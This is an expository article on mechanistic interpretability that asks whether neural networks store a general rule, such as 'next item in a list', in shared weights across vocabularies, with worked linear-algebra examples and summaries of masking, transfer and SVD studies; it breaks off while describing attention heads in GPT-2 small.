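# Splitting neural network weights into shared rules and input-specific content

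## What it means for a rule to have its own weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of techniques for splitting the numbers inside a trained neural network into parts that researchers can study one at a time. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks compute their outputs. Researchers might hope to find a general rule among these parts. For example, a language model trained on prose and code learns to close round brackets with round ones and square brackets with square ones, and the rule "close the open bracket" is the same whatever the symbols are. The network might store this rule in one place, but training might equally well have produced separate routines for round and square brackets that happen to work alike.

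### Weights, activations and rank-one pieces

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers. A layer multiplies the list, written as a vector x, by a grid of numbers called a weight matrix, W. It then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. All the network's weights can be laid end to end to form one long vector. A decomposition splits this vector into *parameter components*, which are vectors of the same length that add up to the original weights.

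The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one. It is the outer product of two vectors, uvᵀ, and it maps an input x to (v·x)u. It multiplies u by v·x, which measures how far x points along v, so it is usually said to read the direction v and write the direction u. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, called *subcomponents*, and its rank is the smallest number needed. This sum is not unique. For example, the identity matrix on a plane can be split along any pair of perpendicular axes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which widens the choice further. Methods for choosing a sum include singular value decomposition, bilinear and tensor factorisation, sorting directions by how many inputs depend on them, and three methods (APD, SPD and VPD) that rely on *ablation*, which means removing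 or scaling down a component to see how the output changes.

Superposition is the reason for allowing so many pieces. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that has a direction in activation space. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions in a plane must overlap, so when one feature is active, its neighbours appear faintly active too. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that later layers can recover its value despite the interference.

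As a result, a weight subcomponent that reads one direction also responds a little to other directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes how strongly a subcomponent responds to an input from whether the output depends on that response.

### Why decompose the weights

Most interpretability research has decomposed activations instead of weights, which is a particular weakness for studying shared rules. The post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, written at the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods which look at activations in isolation tend to find the statistical structure of the activations, which may differ from the structure the network's own computations use. Suppose that a layer's activations encode coloured shapes, which may be red or blue and square or round. Four features can describe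 them, one for each combination, but so can two colour features and two shape features. In the discussion under the post, its authors add that the activations at a single layer cannot settle which description the network uses. The same ambiguity applies to shared rules. If the activations encode a list and a position in it, instead of a colour and a shape, the network might represent positions separately and still use different weights for every combination of list and position.

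Training changes only the weights, so they are a natural place to look for a rule. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, using the stored fact that the sky is blue as an example. Such a fact may involve neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in parameter space implements it. Removing that vector should change the output only where the network uses the fact. Weights can go unused on an input for simple reasons. If a piece of the weights reads a direction v that is perpendicular to the current activations x, then v·x is zero and the piece contributes nothing. Weights that feed a ReLU also contribute nothing through it when it outputs zero.

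The case against activations is weaker than the post's title suggests. Several commenters objected that changing a feature and watching the output gives evidence about what the network uses. The authors replied that this already brings in information about the network's computation, and they seem to be right on that narrow point. Another commenter made a stronger objection, that nobody can learn what A and B are from the weights of a classifier that separates them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats the two kinds of evidence as complementary and describes each weight component by the activation features it reads or writes. Some such pairing is hard to avoid here, since nobody can call a component shared without knowing which inputs belong to which set of symbols.

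### One rule, two vocabularies

Suppose a rule R gives the next item in a list and returns to the first item after the last. R applies to two vocabularies, the seven days of the week and the seven notes do, re, mi, fa, sol, la, ti. It maps Monday to Tuesday and Sunday back to Monday, just as it maps do to re and ti back to do. The vocabularies have the same structure but share no symbols. A network could answer correctly for all fourteen symbols in at least three ways.

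**Case A.** An input map translates Monday and do into the same internal code c₁, Tuesday and re into c₂, and so on up to c₇. If the codes are perpendicular vectors of length one, the matrix

R = c₂c₁ᵀ + c₃c₂ᵀ + … + c₇c₆ᵀ + c₁c₇ᵀ

holds the rule once, with rank seven. An output map then translates the resulting code back into a symbol. But c₂ alone does not determine whether the answer should be Tuesday or re. The activations need a marker for the vocabulary as well, which must travel past R along a direction that R does not read. Munro and Bao (2005), in *A Connectionist Implementation of Identical Elements*, met this difficulty in small networks in which two tasks had their own input and output weights and common weights in between. As they noted, an input from one task could set off the output units of another. They suggested that direct connections from input to output might carry the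 missing context.

In **Case B**, each day has its own code aᵢ, each note has its own code bᵢ, and all fourteen codes are perpendicular. The weight matrix is W = D + N, where D is built from the a's and N from the b's, both in the same way as R. D and N each have rank seven, and W has rank fourteen. When the input is a day, the activations are zero in every direction that N acts on.

In **Case C**, the network mixes shared and separate weights. It might use the same weights for the six ordinary steps but separate weights for each return to the start, from Sunday to Monday and from ti to do. Or each item's activation might contain both a shared code and a private one, with shared and private weights each supplying part of the answer. Superposition makes some mixture likely wherever capacity is limited, because when the codes for days and notes overlap, the weights used for days also slightly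 affect the notes.

All three networks give the same fourteen answers, so no test of their accuracy on these symbols can tell them apart.

### Shared across vocabularies, undivided across items

"The rule has its own component" can mean two things. It can mean that the same component serves the days and the notes. It can also mean that one component serves all seven items of a vocabulary, where there might have been a separate component for each step. A decomposition can have either property without the other, and the example supplies every combination:

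| | Same component for days and notes | Separate components for days and notes |
|---|---|---|
| **One component for all seven steps** | Case A, with R left whole | Case B, split into D and N |
| **One component for each step** | Case A, with R split into seven rank-one pieces | Case B, split into fourteen rank-one pieces |

In the lower left cell, the piece c₂c₁ᵀ maps Monday to Tuesday and do to re. It is fully shared but covers only a seventh of the rule. In the upper right cell, D covers the whole rule for days and does nothing for notes. Finding many small components or one large one therefore shows little or nothing about sharing.

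The internal codes determine whether the rule can be divided by item. With perpendicular codes, the piece c₂c₁ᵀ produces the whole answer for Monday, and the other six pieces contribute nothing. If the network instead spaces the seven codes equally around a circle, "next item" becomes a rotation by one seventh of a turn, which is a matrix of rank two. The rotation is still a sum of seven item pieces, each of the form (2/7)cᵢ₊₁cᵢᵀ, but the Monday piece supplies only two sevenths of the answer for Monday. The other six pieces supply the remaining five sevenths. The pieces are therefore not specific to particular days, because the answer for each day depends on all seven.

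In a thought experiment, Braun and colleagues consider a layer that applies a linear map to language data in d dimensions. A transcoder, a substitute for the layer built from many rarely active units, can describe the map with ever more and ever narrower units; researchers call this *feature splitting*. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter components avoid it because they must add up to the original weights, and that the best decomposition is a single d-dimensional component. Their argument is plausible for the circle but does not hold in general, since with perpendicular codes the seven item pieces also add up exactly to R, and each input needs only one of them.

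### Three tests of a shared component

At a minimum, the network should need a shared component on every vocabulary the rule applies to. Researchers check this by ablation, which means removing components and seeing whether the output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues give each subcomponent a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 on each input, where 0 means it can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. They also require *mechanistic faithfulness*, which means the output must stay the same under every combination of removals among the subcomponents labeled unimportant. This matters because two subcomponents may cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

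Being needed on every vocabulary is a weak criterion by itself. An *always-on component*, one that matters on nearly every input, meets it whether or not it has anything to do with R. A component made of unrelated parts can meet it too. In the version of case C that stores the return to the start separately, one piece reads Sunday's private code a₇ and writes c₁, and another reads ti's private code b₇ and also writes c₁. Their sum, c₁(a₇ + b₇)ᵀ, is still a rank-one matrix, and the network needs it on both vocabularies. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this kind of merger in some of their decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. The criterion must therefore also require that no part of the component be inactive on one vocabulary while another part is active. The merged piece fails this requirement because its b₇ half is inactive on Sunday.

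The next test is to remove the shared component. The network should then fail at "next item" for both days and notes but keep its knowledge of the symbols themselves. For instance, it should still copy Monday when the task is copying, or group Monday with the days and the note do with the notes. This rules out always-on components whose loss damages everything. It also separates the pure cases, since removing D in case B breaks the rule for days but not for notes. In case C, if shared and private weights each supply part of the answer, removing the shared part weakens the rule on both vocabularies but may not break it on either, so an experimenter has to report how far performance fell.

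A shared component should also work with a vocabulary it was not trained on. For seven colours arranged on a wheel, for example, we would keep R fixed and train only new input and output maps. If R is the rule, the network only has to learn the translation. Munro and Bao's design follows this pattern. Their networks had two hidden layers of 16 units each and classified points of a square as inside or outside a region. Two networks learned different regions, such as a square and a triangle, while sharing the weights between the hidden layers. A third network then received those weights, frozen, and learned a new region by adjusting the rest. Dienes, Altmann and Gao, in *Mapping across domains without feedback*, posed a harder version, in which the network had to transfer an artificial grammar between domains, such as from tones to letters, without feedback on whether its answers were right.

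Success with a new vocabulary does not establish that the rule is shared, however. In case B, the new input map can translate the colours into the codes for the days, and D can then apply its copy of the rule, so the network passes although it holds two separate copies. Case A differs because removing the component that handles the colours breaks both days and notes. Failure is not conclusive either, since freezing weights leaves fewer numbers to adjust, and a new task may need more freedom than the input and output maps provide.

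### What the network learned and what a method reports

A decomposition can contain a shared component where the network has none, or miss one that the network has, so it may not show whether training produced case A, B or C. A method might treat all of W in case B as a single component. The network needs that component on days and on notes, and removing it breaks the rule for both, although D and N have nothing in common. Only the rider about idle parts exposes the error. Conversely, a method might split a shared rule so finely that its pieces look like separate memories of particular symbols. In a toy model, the experimenter can write the weights by hand and so know the right answer beforehand, but no such answer is available for a trained language model.

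The difficulty also arises outside the study of weights. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2. A network could double x and then add two, or add one and then double. A linear decoder, a simple readout fitted to the activations, recovered both 2x and x + 1 from all three hidden layers, so finding either quantity did not show which method a network used. They therefore tested learning speed. A network that doubles first should adapt faster to 4x + 2 than to 4x + 4, and one that adds first should do the opposite. Across six such comparisons per network, 67 of the 100 networks showed a consistent preference. No independent evidence confirmed that these preferences matched the networks' internal steps, and the paper also describes a handcrafted network for which learning speed and a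 search for parts point to different algorithms. Training new input and output maps around a frozen rule is also a test of transfer, so its result can differ from that of a decomposition, and neither result automatically takes precedence.

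## Whether trained networks reuse weights across vocabularies

A method can correctly report a shared component only if the network has learned one. The most direct experiments on whether networks learn shared components date from 1995 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than current language models. They show what training can do, but they are not a guide to current systems. Their results also seem to conflict at first. Networks that add two pairs of numbers seem to learn addition twice, but a theory of learning in a simpler kind of network predicts a bias towards sharing.

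### Finding the weights behind a task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task. They froze the network and gave every weight a switch that either keeps it (1) or sets it to zero (0). The full set of switches is called a *weight mask*.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, works by small adjustments and cannot directly adjust a switch with two positions. Csordás and colleagues therefore train a real number lᵢ for each weight. The switch is on with probability

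σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)),

which starts at 0.9. At each step they draw switch settings at random from these probabilities, run the masked network on the chosen subtask and measure its error. When they work out how to reduce the error, they treat each 0 or 1 as the smooth quantity from which they rounded it, so the error can push lᵢ up or down. A penalty, α Σ lᵢ, pushes every lᵢ down, so that only weights the subtask needs should stay on. At the end they keep the weights whose probability exceeds one half.

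The switches have only two positions because rescaling the weights might create a new function. If the penalty strength, α, is too low, masks keep unnecessary weights and unrelated tasks appear to share them, but if α is too high, masks lose weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues raise α on the full task until accuracy starts to fall, then reduce it slightly.

Csordás and colleagues use the masks to test for two properties. A network *specialises* if it uses different weights for very different functions, and it *reuses* weights if it performs the same function with the same weights each time. A shared component requires reuse. The overlap between two masks is one measure of reuse, but they rely more on ablation. They invert a mask, which removes exactly the weights that one subtask needed, and test what the network can still do.

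### One operation on two pairs of numbers

In the double-addition experiment, a network receives four numbers and must output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own input and output units, so the pairs serve as two vocabularies with the same structure, and addition is the rule they share. The numbers in both pairs come from the same distribution, so nothing in the data would lead the network to treat the pairs differently.

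A feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, cannot send both sums through the same hidden units at once. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair to zero. They also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that process input over several steps, and gave some of them both pairs together and others one pair after the other.

The masks for the two pairs overlapped little in every case. The accuracies below were measured after removing the weights in pair 1's mask. Random guessing would score 1%.

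| Network | Layers ablated | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | All | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Hidden only | 7% | 62% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | All | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Hidden only | 16% | 97% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | All | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Hidden only | 25% | 94% |

When the ablation covers all layers, pair 1 must do worse because it loses its private input and output weights. Pair 2's survival is more informative, because pair 2 should have failed too if the network had stored addition once, as in case A of the days and notes. The hidden-only rows are a cleaner test because the network keeps all the input and output weights needed for the full task. The LSTMs still add pair 2 almost perfectly, but the feedforward network drops to 62%, so its hidden layers separate the pairs only partly.

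In a companion experiment, the network either added or multiplied the same two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations, and an extra input specified which to perform. Removing the weights used for addition left the feedforward network with 69% accuracy on multiplication and the LSTM with 6%. The LSTM separated two copies of one operation far better than it separated two different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

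The experimenters then tested a case where reuse should be easier. A network learned to classify handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled, then learned the same task with a new shuffle, and so on. A new first layer can undo each shuffle, so all the later layers could stay the same. The experimenters froze the weights that each task used and reset the first layer every time. Tasks still shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran out of free ones, and only then did sharing rise. Reuse was possible, because the later layers shared far more when the experimenters started each new mask with a strong preference for old weights.

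Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing, which was also a problem in Case A. To reuse an adder, a network must convert both pairs into the same internal code and then send each answer to the right output units. Ordinary weights have to do this while also transforming the data, and the experiments suggest that this combination is hard to learn.

### Searching for a named subroutine

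Csordás and colleagues also studied SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions, here "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a subset where "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did badly on combinations that included "jump", although the subset still required all the rules. They inferred that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations.

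That inference is weaker than the inference from double addition. The mask's most visible effect on the LSTM was in the output layer, where it removed almost half of the weights for the jump action. But the penalty favours the smallest set of weights that can produce "JUMP" in isolation, and even a network with a shared rule needs private weights to turn the rule's result into that symbol.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) raise a different objection, that nobody had looked in these networks for a general "repeat" operation. In their own experiments, they search for subroutines they name beforehand. A network sees four images and must pick the one that breaks a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". It might check "inside" and "contact" separately, or store a template for the two together.

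Once the network has learned the task, Lepori and colleagues freeze it and train a mask on a version of the task where only "inside" matters, using a deterministic method instead of random switches. They then return to the original rule and test the subnetwork the mask selects on images that break that rule in just one way. A subnetwork for "inside" should do well when the odd image fails "inside" and badly when it fails "contact". Removing the same weights from the full network should have the opposite effect.

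Lepori and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet50 and a wider variant, which are image-recognition networks, and in BERT-Small, a language model with four hidden layers. The language tasks tested grammatical agreement, such as between "house" and "is" in "the house near the fields is on fire". In ResNet50 networks that combined number with contact, a small removable subnetwork handled contact, but number seemed to be spread more widely. They also ran the procedure on randomly initialised models as controls, and three of their result patterns, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from these controls. Pretraining, which means training on general data before the task itself, made the subnetworks in BERT-Small more reliably separable on all the language tasks but had no apparent benefit in vision.

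This is evidence of specialisation rather than reuse. "Inside" and "contact" are different operations, and Lepori and colleagues trained a new network for each combined rule, so they could not check whether one network used the same weights for "inside" in two settings. Their objection to the SCAN experiment is fair, but it is weak against double addition, where the masks did target the operation itself. The two sets of results are compatible because a network can use different weights for different operations and also keep separate copies of the same operation.

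### The network or the mask

Low overlap between masks could still be an artefact of the method. Csordás and colleagues checked this by building a shared adder by hand. They took a trained feedforward network and copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers processed both pairs identically. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. Mask training can therefore detect shared weights, and it does not pick arbitrarily among equally good sets of weights, since the two masks would then have differed here too.

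This check covers only the case where both pairs produce identical hidden activity. Suppose instead that two hidden units each carry the rule for both days and notes, and that either unit is enough by itself. If one responds slightly more strongly to days and the other to notes, each mask may keep only the unit that responds more strongly to its vocabulary. The masks will then not overlap, although both units serve both vocabularies.

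One result suggests that such spare routes exist. When Csordás and colleagues restored every input and output weight but left out the hidden weights in one pair's mask, accuracy was around 90% on both pairs, including the one whose hidden weights were missing. They offer no firm explanation and did not establish whether the spare routes run through the other pair's weights. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether the network has a shared rule with backups or two separate rules.

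Masking individual weights causes a further problem, because a network's mechanisms need not line up with single entries of its matrices. Take a layer whose weight matrix is the identity on a plane, and suppose that days arrive along d = (1, 1) and notes along n = (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

I = ½ddᵀ + ½nnᵀ.

The piece ½ddᵀ processes days and contributes nothing for notes, while ½nnᵀ does the reverse. But the identity matrix's only nonzero weights are its two 1s, and each vocabulary needs both. Masks over single weights would therefore show complete sharing, even though separate pieces process the two vocabularies.

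This error makes masks overstate sharing, so it cannot by itself explain why Csordás and colleagues found so little sharing. Their result is reasonably good evidence that the LSTMs did not depend on a single adder, but weaker evidence about the feedforward networks. Lepori and colleagues' finding about number is more vulnerable to this error. A subroutine may occupy only a few directions in weight space but involve nearly every weight, and a mask would then make it look diffuse. The ablation-based methods APD, SPD and VPD avoid this problem by masking learned components instead of single weights.

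### Why shared pathways learn faster

There is also a theoretical reason to expect sharing under some conditions. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse gated deep linear networks. The layers of such a network only multiply by matrices, but gates, which the experimenter sets in advance, switch parts of it on or off for each input. The main example has M input vocabularies and M output vocabularies, which gives M² possible routes from an input to an output, and the task is the same on every route. Each input vocabulary has its own input matrix, and each output vocabulary its own output matrix. Between these matrices, the routes may share one hidden matrix or use separate ones.

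Both arrangements can solve the task, but they learn at different speeds. The update to a matrix is a sum with one term for each trained route that passes through it, so a matrix that serves many routes receives more signal. Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden matrix. P = 1 then means no sharing and P = M² means complete sharing. If training covers every route and starts from small, roughly balanced weights, learning follows

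τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₁B₂ (S − B₁²B₂D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² (S − B₁²B₂D).

Here B₂ is how strongly the hidden matrix transmits one pattern in the data, and B₁ is the corresponding strength for the input and output matrices. S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the time scale. The final bracket is the remaining error, which reaches zero when B₁²B₂ = S/D.

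P does not appear in the bracket, so it affects only the speed of learning, and every degree of sharing leads to the same final accuracy. With ten vocabularies on each side, going from no sharing to complete sharing raises the factor in the first equation from 1/100 to 1/10 and the factor in the second from 1/100 to 1. If a network has both shared and separate pathways, they all reduce the same error. The shared pathway learns faster and removes most of that error first, so the separate pathways learn little.

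Shared pathways dominate only under certain conditions, one of which is that training covers enough routes. In simulations with ten vocabularies, they began to dominate reliably when training covered about 40% of the routes. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with images from two standard datasets, in tasks that combined up to 100 transformations of the input with 100 of the output. Above that threshold, the networks performed almost as well on untrained routes as on trained ones. This is stronger evidence of sharing than similar hidden activity would be, because a pathway reserved for an untrained route would have learned nothing.

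Reuse also depends on the starting weights. Networks that began with large weights also fitted all the training routes, but they kept a separate internal code for each input vocabulary and failed on untrained routes. The gates must also be correct from the start. They solve the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues blamed for the lack of reuse, and the theory does not explain how an ordinary network would learn to solve it.

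These conditions partly reconcile the theory with double addition. Suppose training pairs each of M input vocabularies with K output vocabularies. A fully shared hidden matrix then receives signal from KM routes, and each input or output matrix on the shared pathway receives it from K. Every matrix on a separate pathway receives signal from only one route. In double addition, as with the days and notes, the network answers each vocabulary only in its own symbols, so K is 1. The input and output matrices then gain nothing from sharing, and with two vocabularies the signal to the hidden matrix only doubles. Even with the gates supplied, the network would have only a weak incentive to learn a common adder. The incentive would be stronger if the network had to name the next day in both English and French, whichever language the question used, because each input vocabulary would then lead to two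 outputs.

### A frozen core with new symbols

Experimenters can also build reuse into a network and test whether it works. *The transfer of implicit knowledge across domains* (Dienes, Altmann and colleagues, 1995) describes a network designed to transfer an artificial grammar between vocabularies. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol, using recurrent connections to take earlier symbols into account. Each vocabulary has its own input and output units, and both connect to the same two hidden layers. The network first learns strings from one vocabulary, such as syllables.

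The experimenters then freeze the core, which consists of the recurrent weights and the weights between the hidden layers. The units for a second vocabulary, such as graphic symbols, start with random connections, and only these connections can change. The network goes through each new string several times, predicting the next symbol and adjusting these connections. If its predictions are good on the last pass, it classifies the string as grammatical. It receives no information about which strings are correct or which graphic corresponds to which syllable.

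A core trained on the right grammar gave an advantage of up to 10% over a core trained on a different grammar, so the grammar itself helped, not just prior training. The network also did equally well on strings without repeated symbols, so it was not just recognising patterns of repetition. Transfer was about 70% of the maximum possible, if performance in the original vocabulary is taken as the maximum.

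People also transfer grammars imperfectly. *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, by Dienes and Altmann, points out that they may struggle to find the mapping, or some of their knowledge may be tied to the original symbols. In the network, an imperfect mapping is the more likely cause, because new connections that translated every graphic exactly into the code for its syllable, and back again, would in principle restore full performance.

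The network therefore passes the third test of a shared component, which is that it works with new symbols. But the core was trained on only one vocabulary and then frozen, so the network had to reuse it. The result does not show that a network trained on both vocabularies would use the same weights for them.

In *Grammar Transfer in a Second Order Recurrent Neural Network*, Negishi and Hanson note that Dienes and colleagues had to freeze part of their network to stop new learning from overwriting the old. Negishi and Hanson let every weight change, and their second language had a different grammar as well as different words. The network had to judge where a sentence could end. They tested four pairs of grammars in both directions. Earlier training reduced the number of sentences needed for the second grammar by 26% to 41% in four of the eight cases, made little difference in two, and increased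 the number by 12% and 67% in the other two. Because the grammar changed along with the vocabulary, the increases cannot be attributed to the new symbols alone.

Negishi and Hanson also looked for the source of the savings. If the network had carried over the states of the first grammar, the savings should have been larger when its hidden activity organised those states more clearly, but they found no significant correlation. They suspect that the network reused some of the boundaries it had learned to draw between groups of inputs. A network may therefore learn a second vocabulary faster by reusing such boundaries, without reusing the whole rule.

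## Singular value decomposition and the limits of reading one matrix

Even if training has produced a shared rule, researchers still have to find it in the weights. The standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces is singular value decomposition (SVD), which requires neither data nor further training. SVD gives only one answer for almost every matrix, so it leaves the experimenter few choices. The exceptions are matrices in which two pieces have the same strength, as happens when a matrix contains two copies of one rule.

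### What the decomposition finds

SVD writes a weight matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … .

The vectors vᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the vectors uᵢ. The positive numbers σᵢ are the *singular values*, ordered from largest to smallest. Each term is a subcomponent that reads vᵢ and writes uᵢ with strength σᵢ, and there are as many terms as the rank of the matrix. Among all inputs of length one, v₁ produces the longest output. Among those perpendicular to v₁, v₂ produces the longest, and so on. Keeping only the first k terms gives the rank-k matrix closest to W, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

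To see what SVD does to a rule, shorten the lists of days and notes to two items each, Monday and Tuesday, and do and re. "Next item" then swaps the two items of a list. Let the matrix for one list be

R = [[0, 2], [1, 0]],

where each inner bracket is a row. It answers Monday with Tuesday at strength 1, and Tuesday with Monday at strength 2. The strengths differ only to keep R's own singular values, 2 and 1, apart. SVD splits R into one piece for each item, so even in the simplest case it divides the rule by item.

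### The products inside an attention head

Some matrices in a network should not be decomposed on their own. Most of the studies below concern attention heads in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps an activation vector xⱼ for each token (a word or part of a word). Each head reads these vectors and adds its output to them, and the running total is called the residual stream.

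A head has four weight matrices. W_Q turns the vector at position i into a query, and W_K turns the vector at position j into a key. Up to a constant, the attention score between the two positions is

(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ.

W_V turns xⱼ into a value, and W_O maps values back into the residual stream. Position j contributes W_O W_V xⱼ, multiplied by the attention it receives. The head's four weight matrices affect the rest of the network only through two products, the query-key matrix W_QᵀW_K and the value-output matrix W_O W_V.

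The space between two multiplied matrices has no preferred basis. For any invertible matrix M,

W_O W_V = (W_O M)(M⁻¹W_V),

so a network could store the right-hand pair instead and behave identically. Suppose that the product is R. One network might have W_V equal to the identity and W_O equal to R. Another might have W_V = [[10, 0], [0, 1]] and W_O = [[0, 2], [0.1, 0]]. Someone who decomposed W_V would find equal strengths in the first network and a tenfold difference in the second, although both heads compute the same thing. SVD of the product avoids this problem.

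In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each attention head works in 64. The products are therefore 768 × 768 matrices with rank at most 64. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) edit such a product by setting one singular value to zero and splitting the result back into two matrices, each of which has the square roots of the remaining singular values as its own singular values.

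This solution does not cover every layer. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which transform queries and keys according to their positions, and Merullo and colleagues could not compute a single query-key matrix for these models. In the other main kind of transformer layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit between the two weight matrices. The hidden units therefore form a preferred basis, but the two matrices cannot be combined into one. A singular direction of the first matrix usually affects many units, so its effect after the nonlinear function can depend on which other directions are active.

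### Two copies of a rule

Now put days and notes into one weight matrix. If each list has its own copy of R, as in case B, the matrix has R in two diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere:

I⊗R = [[R, 0], [0, R]].

The *Kronecker product* A⊗B is the matrix obtained by replacing each entry a of A with the block aB, and I is the 2 × 2 identity. The singular values are 2, 2, 1, 1.

One valid decomposition has a separate piece for each item of each list. But the two pieces of strength 2 can equally well be

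- one that reads (Tuesday + re)/√2 and writes (Monday + do)/√2, and
- one that reads (Tuesday − re)/√2 and writes (Monday − do)/√2.

When the input is Tuesday, the first piece outputs Monday + do and the second outputs Monday − do. The do terms cancel, so the sum is twice Monday, as it should be. Any other rotation of the pair also works, and the pieces of strength 1 can be rotated among themselves in the same way. The same matrix can therefore have one SVD in which every piece serves both lists and another in which none does.

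Trained weights rarely contain exact ties, but when singular values are nearly tied, a one per cent difference in the weights can determine whether the rule appears to be shared. If the copies affect each other slightly, so that the matrix is [[R, 0.01R], [0.01R, R]], the singular values are 2.02, 1.98, 1.01 and 0.99, and the only valid pieces are fully mixed. If instead the copy for days is one per cent stronger and the copies do not affect each other, the singular values are 2.02, 2, 1.01 and 1, and the pieces separate the lists completely.

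Stronger coupling removes the ties but raises a different difficulty. Consider the mixture

[[2R, R], [R, 2R]],

in which each list drives its own answer at double strength and the other list's answer at single strength. It has four distinct singular values, so its pieces are fixed apart from their signs (each direction below is divided by √2).

| Singular value | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tuesday + re | Monday + do |
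| 3 | Monday + do | Tuesday + re |
| 2 | Tuesday − re | Monday − do |
| 1 | Monday − do | Tuesday − re |

The first two pieces represent what the lists have in common, and the last two represent how they differ. The swap appears in both halves, so this split does not separate the rule from the symbols. If we remove the last two pieces, Tuesday produces equal amounts of Monday and do, so the network still moves to the next item but no longer distinguishes days from notes. Removing the first two instead leaves a weaker swap that wrongly subtracts the note, so Tuesday produces Monday minus do.

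One could also describe the mixture as a common pathway, [[R, R], [R, R]], plus a private copy of R for each list, but SVD does not return this description. In the directions listed in the first two rows of the table, the common pathway alone has singular values 4 and 2, and the private copies add 2 and 1, giving 6 and 3. The strongest pieces therefore combine shared and private weights. One cannot tell from the matrix which description is right, since both add up to the same numbers.

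### Recovering the rule when the blocks are known

A different way of arranging the matrix does recover R. Van Loan and Pitsianis introduced it in 1993, and Cai, Chen and Xiao (2019), in *KoPA*, set out the procedure. Divide the matrix into blocks of equal size, write out the entries of each block as a single row, and stack these rows into a new matrix. For the two separate copies, the result is

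(0, 2, 1, 0)

(0, 0, 0, 0)

(0, 0, 0, 0)

(0, 2, 1, 0).

Every row is a multiple of (0, 2, 1, 0), so the rearranged matrix has rank one. Its single singular piece consists of (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 0), up to scale, which fold back into the 2 × 2 matrices I and R. The mixture also becomes a rank-one matrix, with rows equal to 2, 1, 1 and 2 times (0, 2, 1, 0). Its factors are [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and R. In both cases, R is the rule and the other factor shows how the lists affect each other.

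Rank one means that every block performs the same operation, but it doesn't establish that the lists share weights. In I⊗R, the lists do not share weights. We can see this from the first factor, because the identity has no entries connecting one list to the other.

The method works here because we already know which coordinates belong to which list and which day corresponds to which note. Suppose we know the lists but write the notes in the order re, do. The lower block is then [[0, 1], [2, 0]], and the rearranged matrix has singular values 3 and 1 instead of one nonzero value. Its leading piece describes a swap with strength 1.5 in both directions. This is an average of the two blocks, so it doesn't show that R is stronger in one direction than in the other.

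Cai and colleagues address part of this problem by choosing the block sizes, which are usually unknown, with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The right sizes can make a large difference. On a 512 × 512 photograph, the best ordinary rank-one matrix accounts for 28% of the variation, while the best single Kronecker product with blocks of 32 × 16 accounts for 72% with the same number of parameters. But the score compares block sizes for a fixed order of rows and columns. Unlike the pixels in a photograph, a network's activations have no meaningful order, and an item's code may be a direction across many coordinates.

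Searching for the codes that give the best fit would not help much either, because every 4 × 4 matrix with singular values 2, 2, 1, 1 equals I⊗R under a suitable choice of perpendicular codes. A good fit is therefore evidence of a common rule only if the codes and their matching come from another source, such as the activations that the symbols produce.

### A channel for positions in a list

Despite these problems, researchers have used SVD to find something close to a rule that works the same way whatever symbols it is applied to. Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced this behaviour to particular attention heads. A duplicate-token head detects the repeated name, and inhibition heads in later layers use this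 signal to reduce the attention that a mover head gives to John. The mover head then copies the name it attends to.

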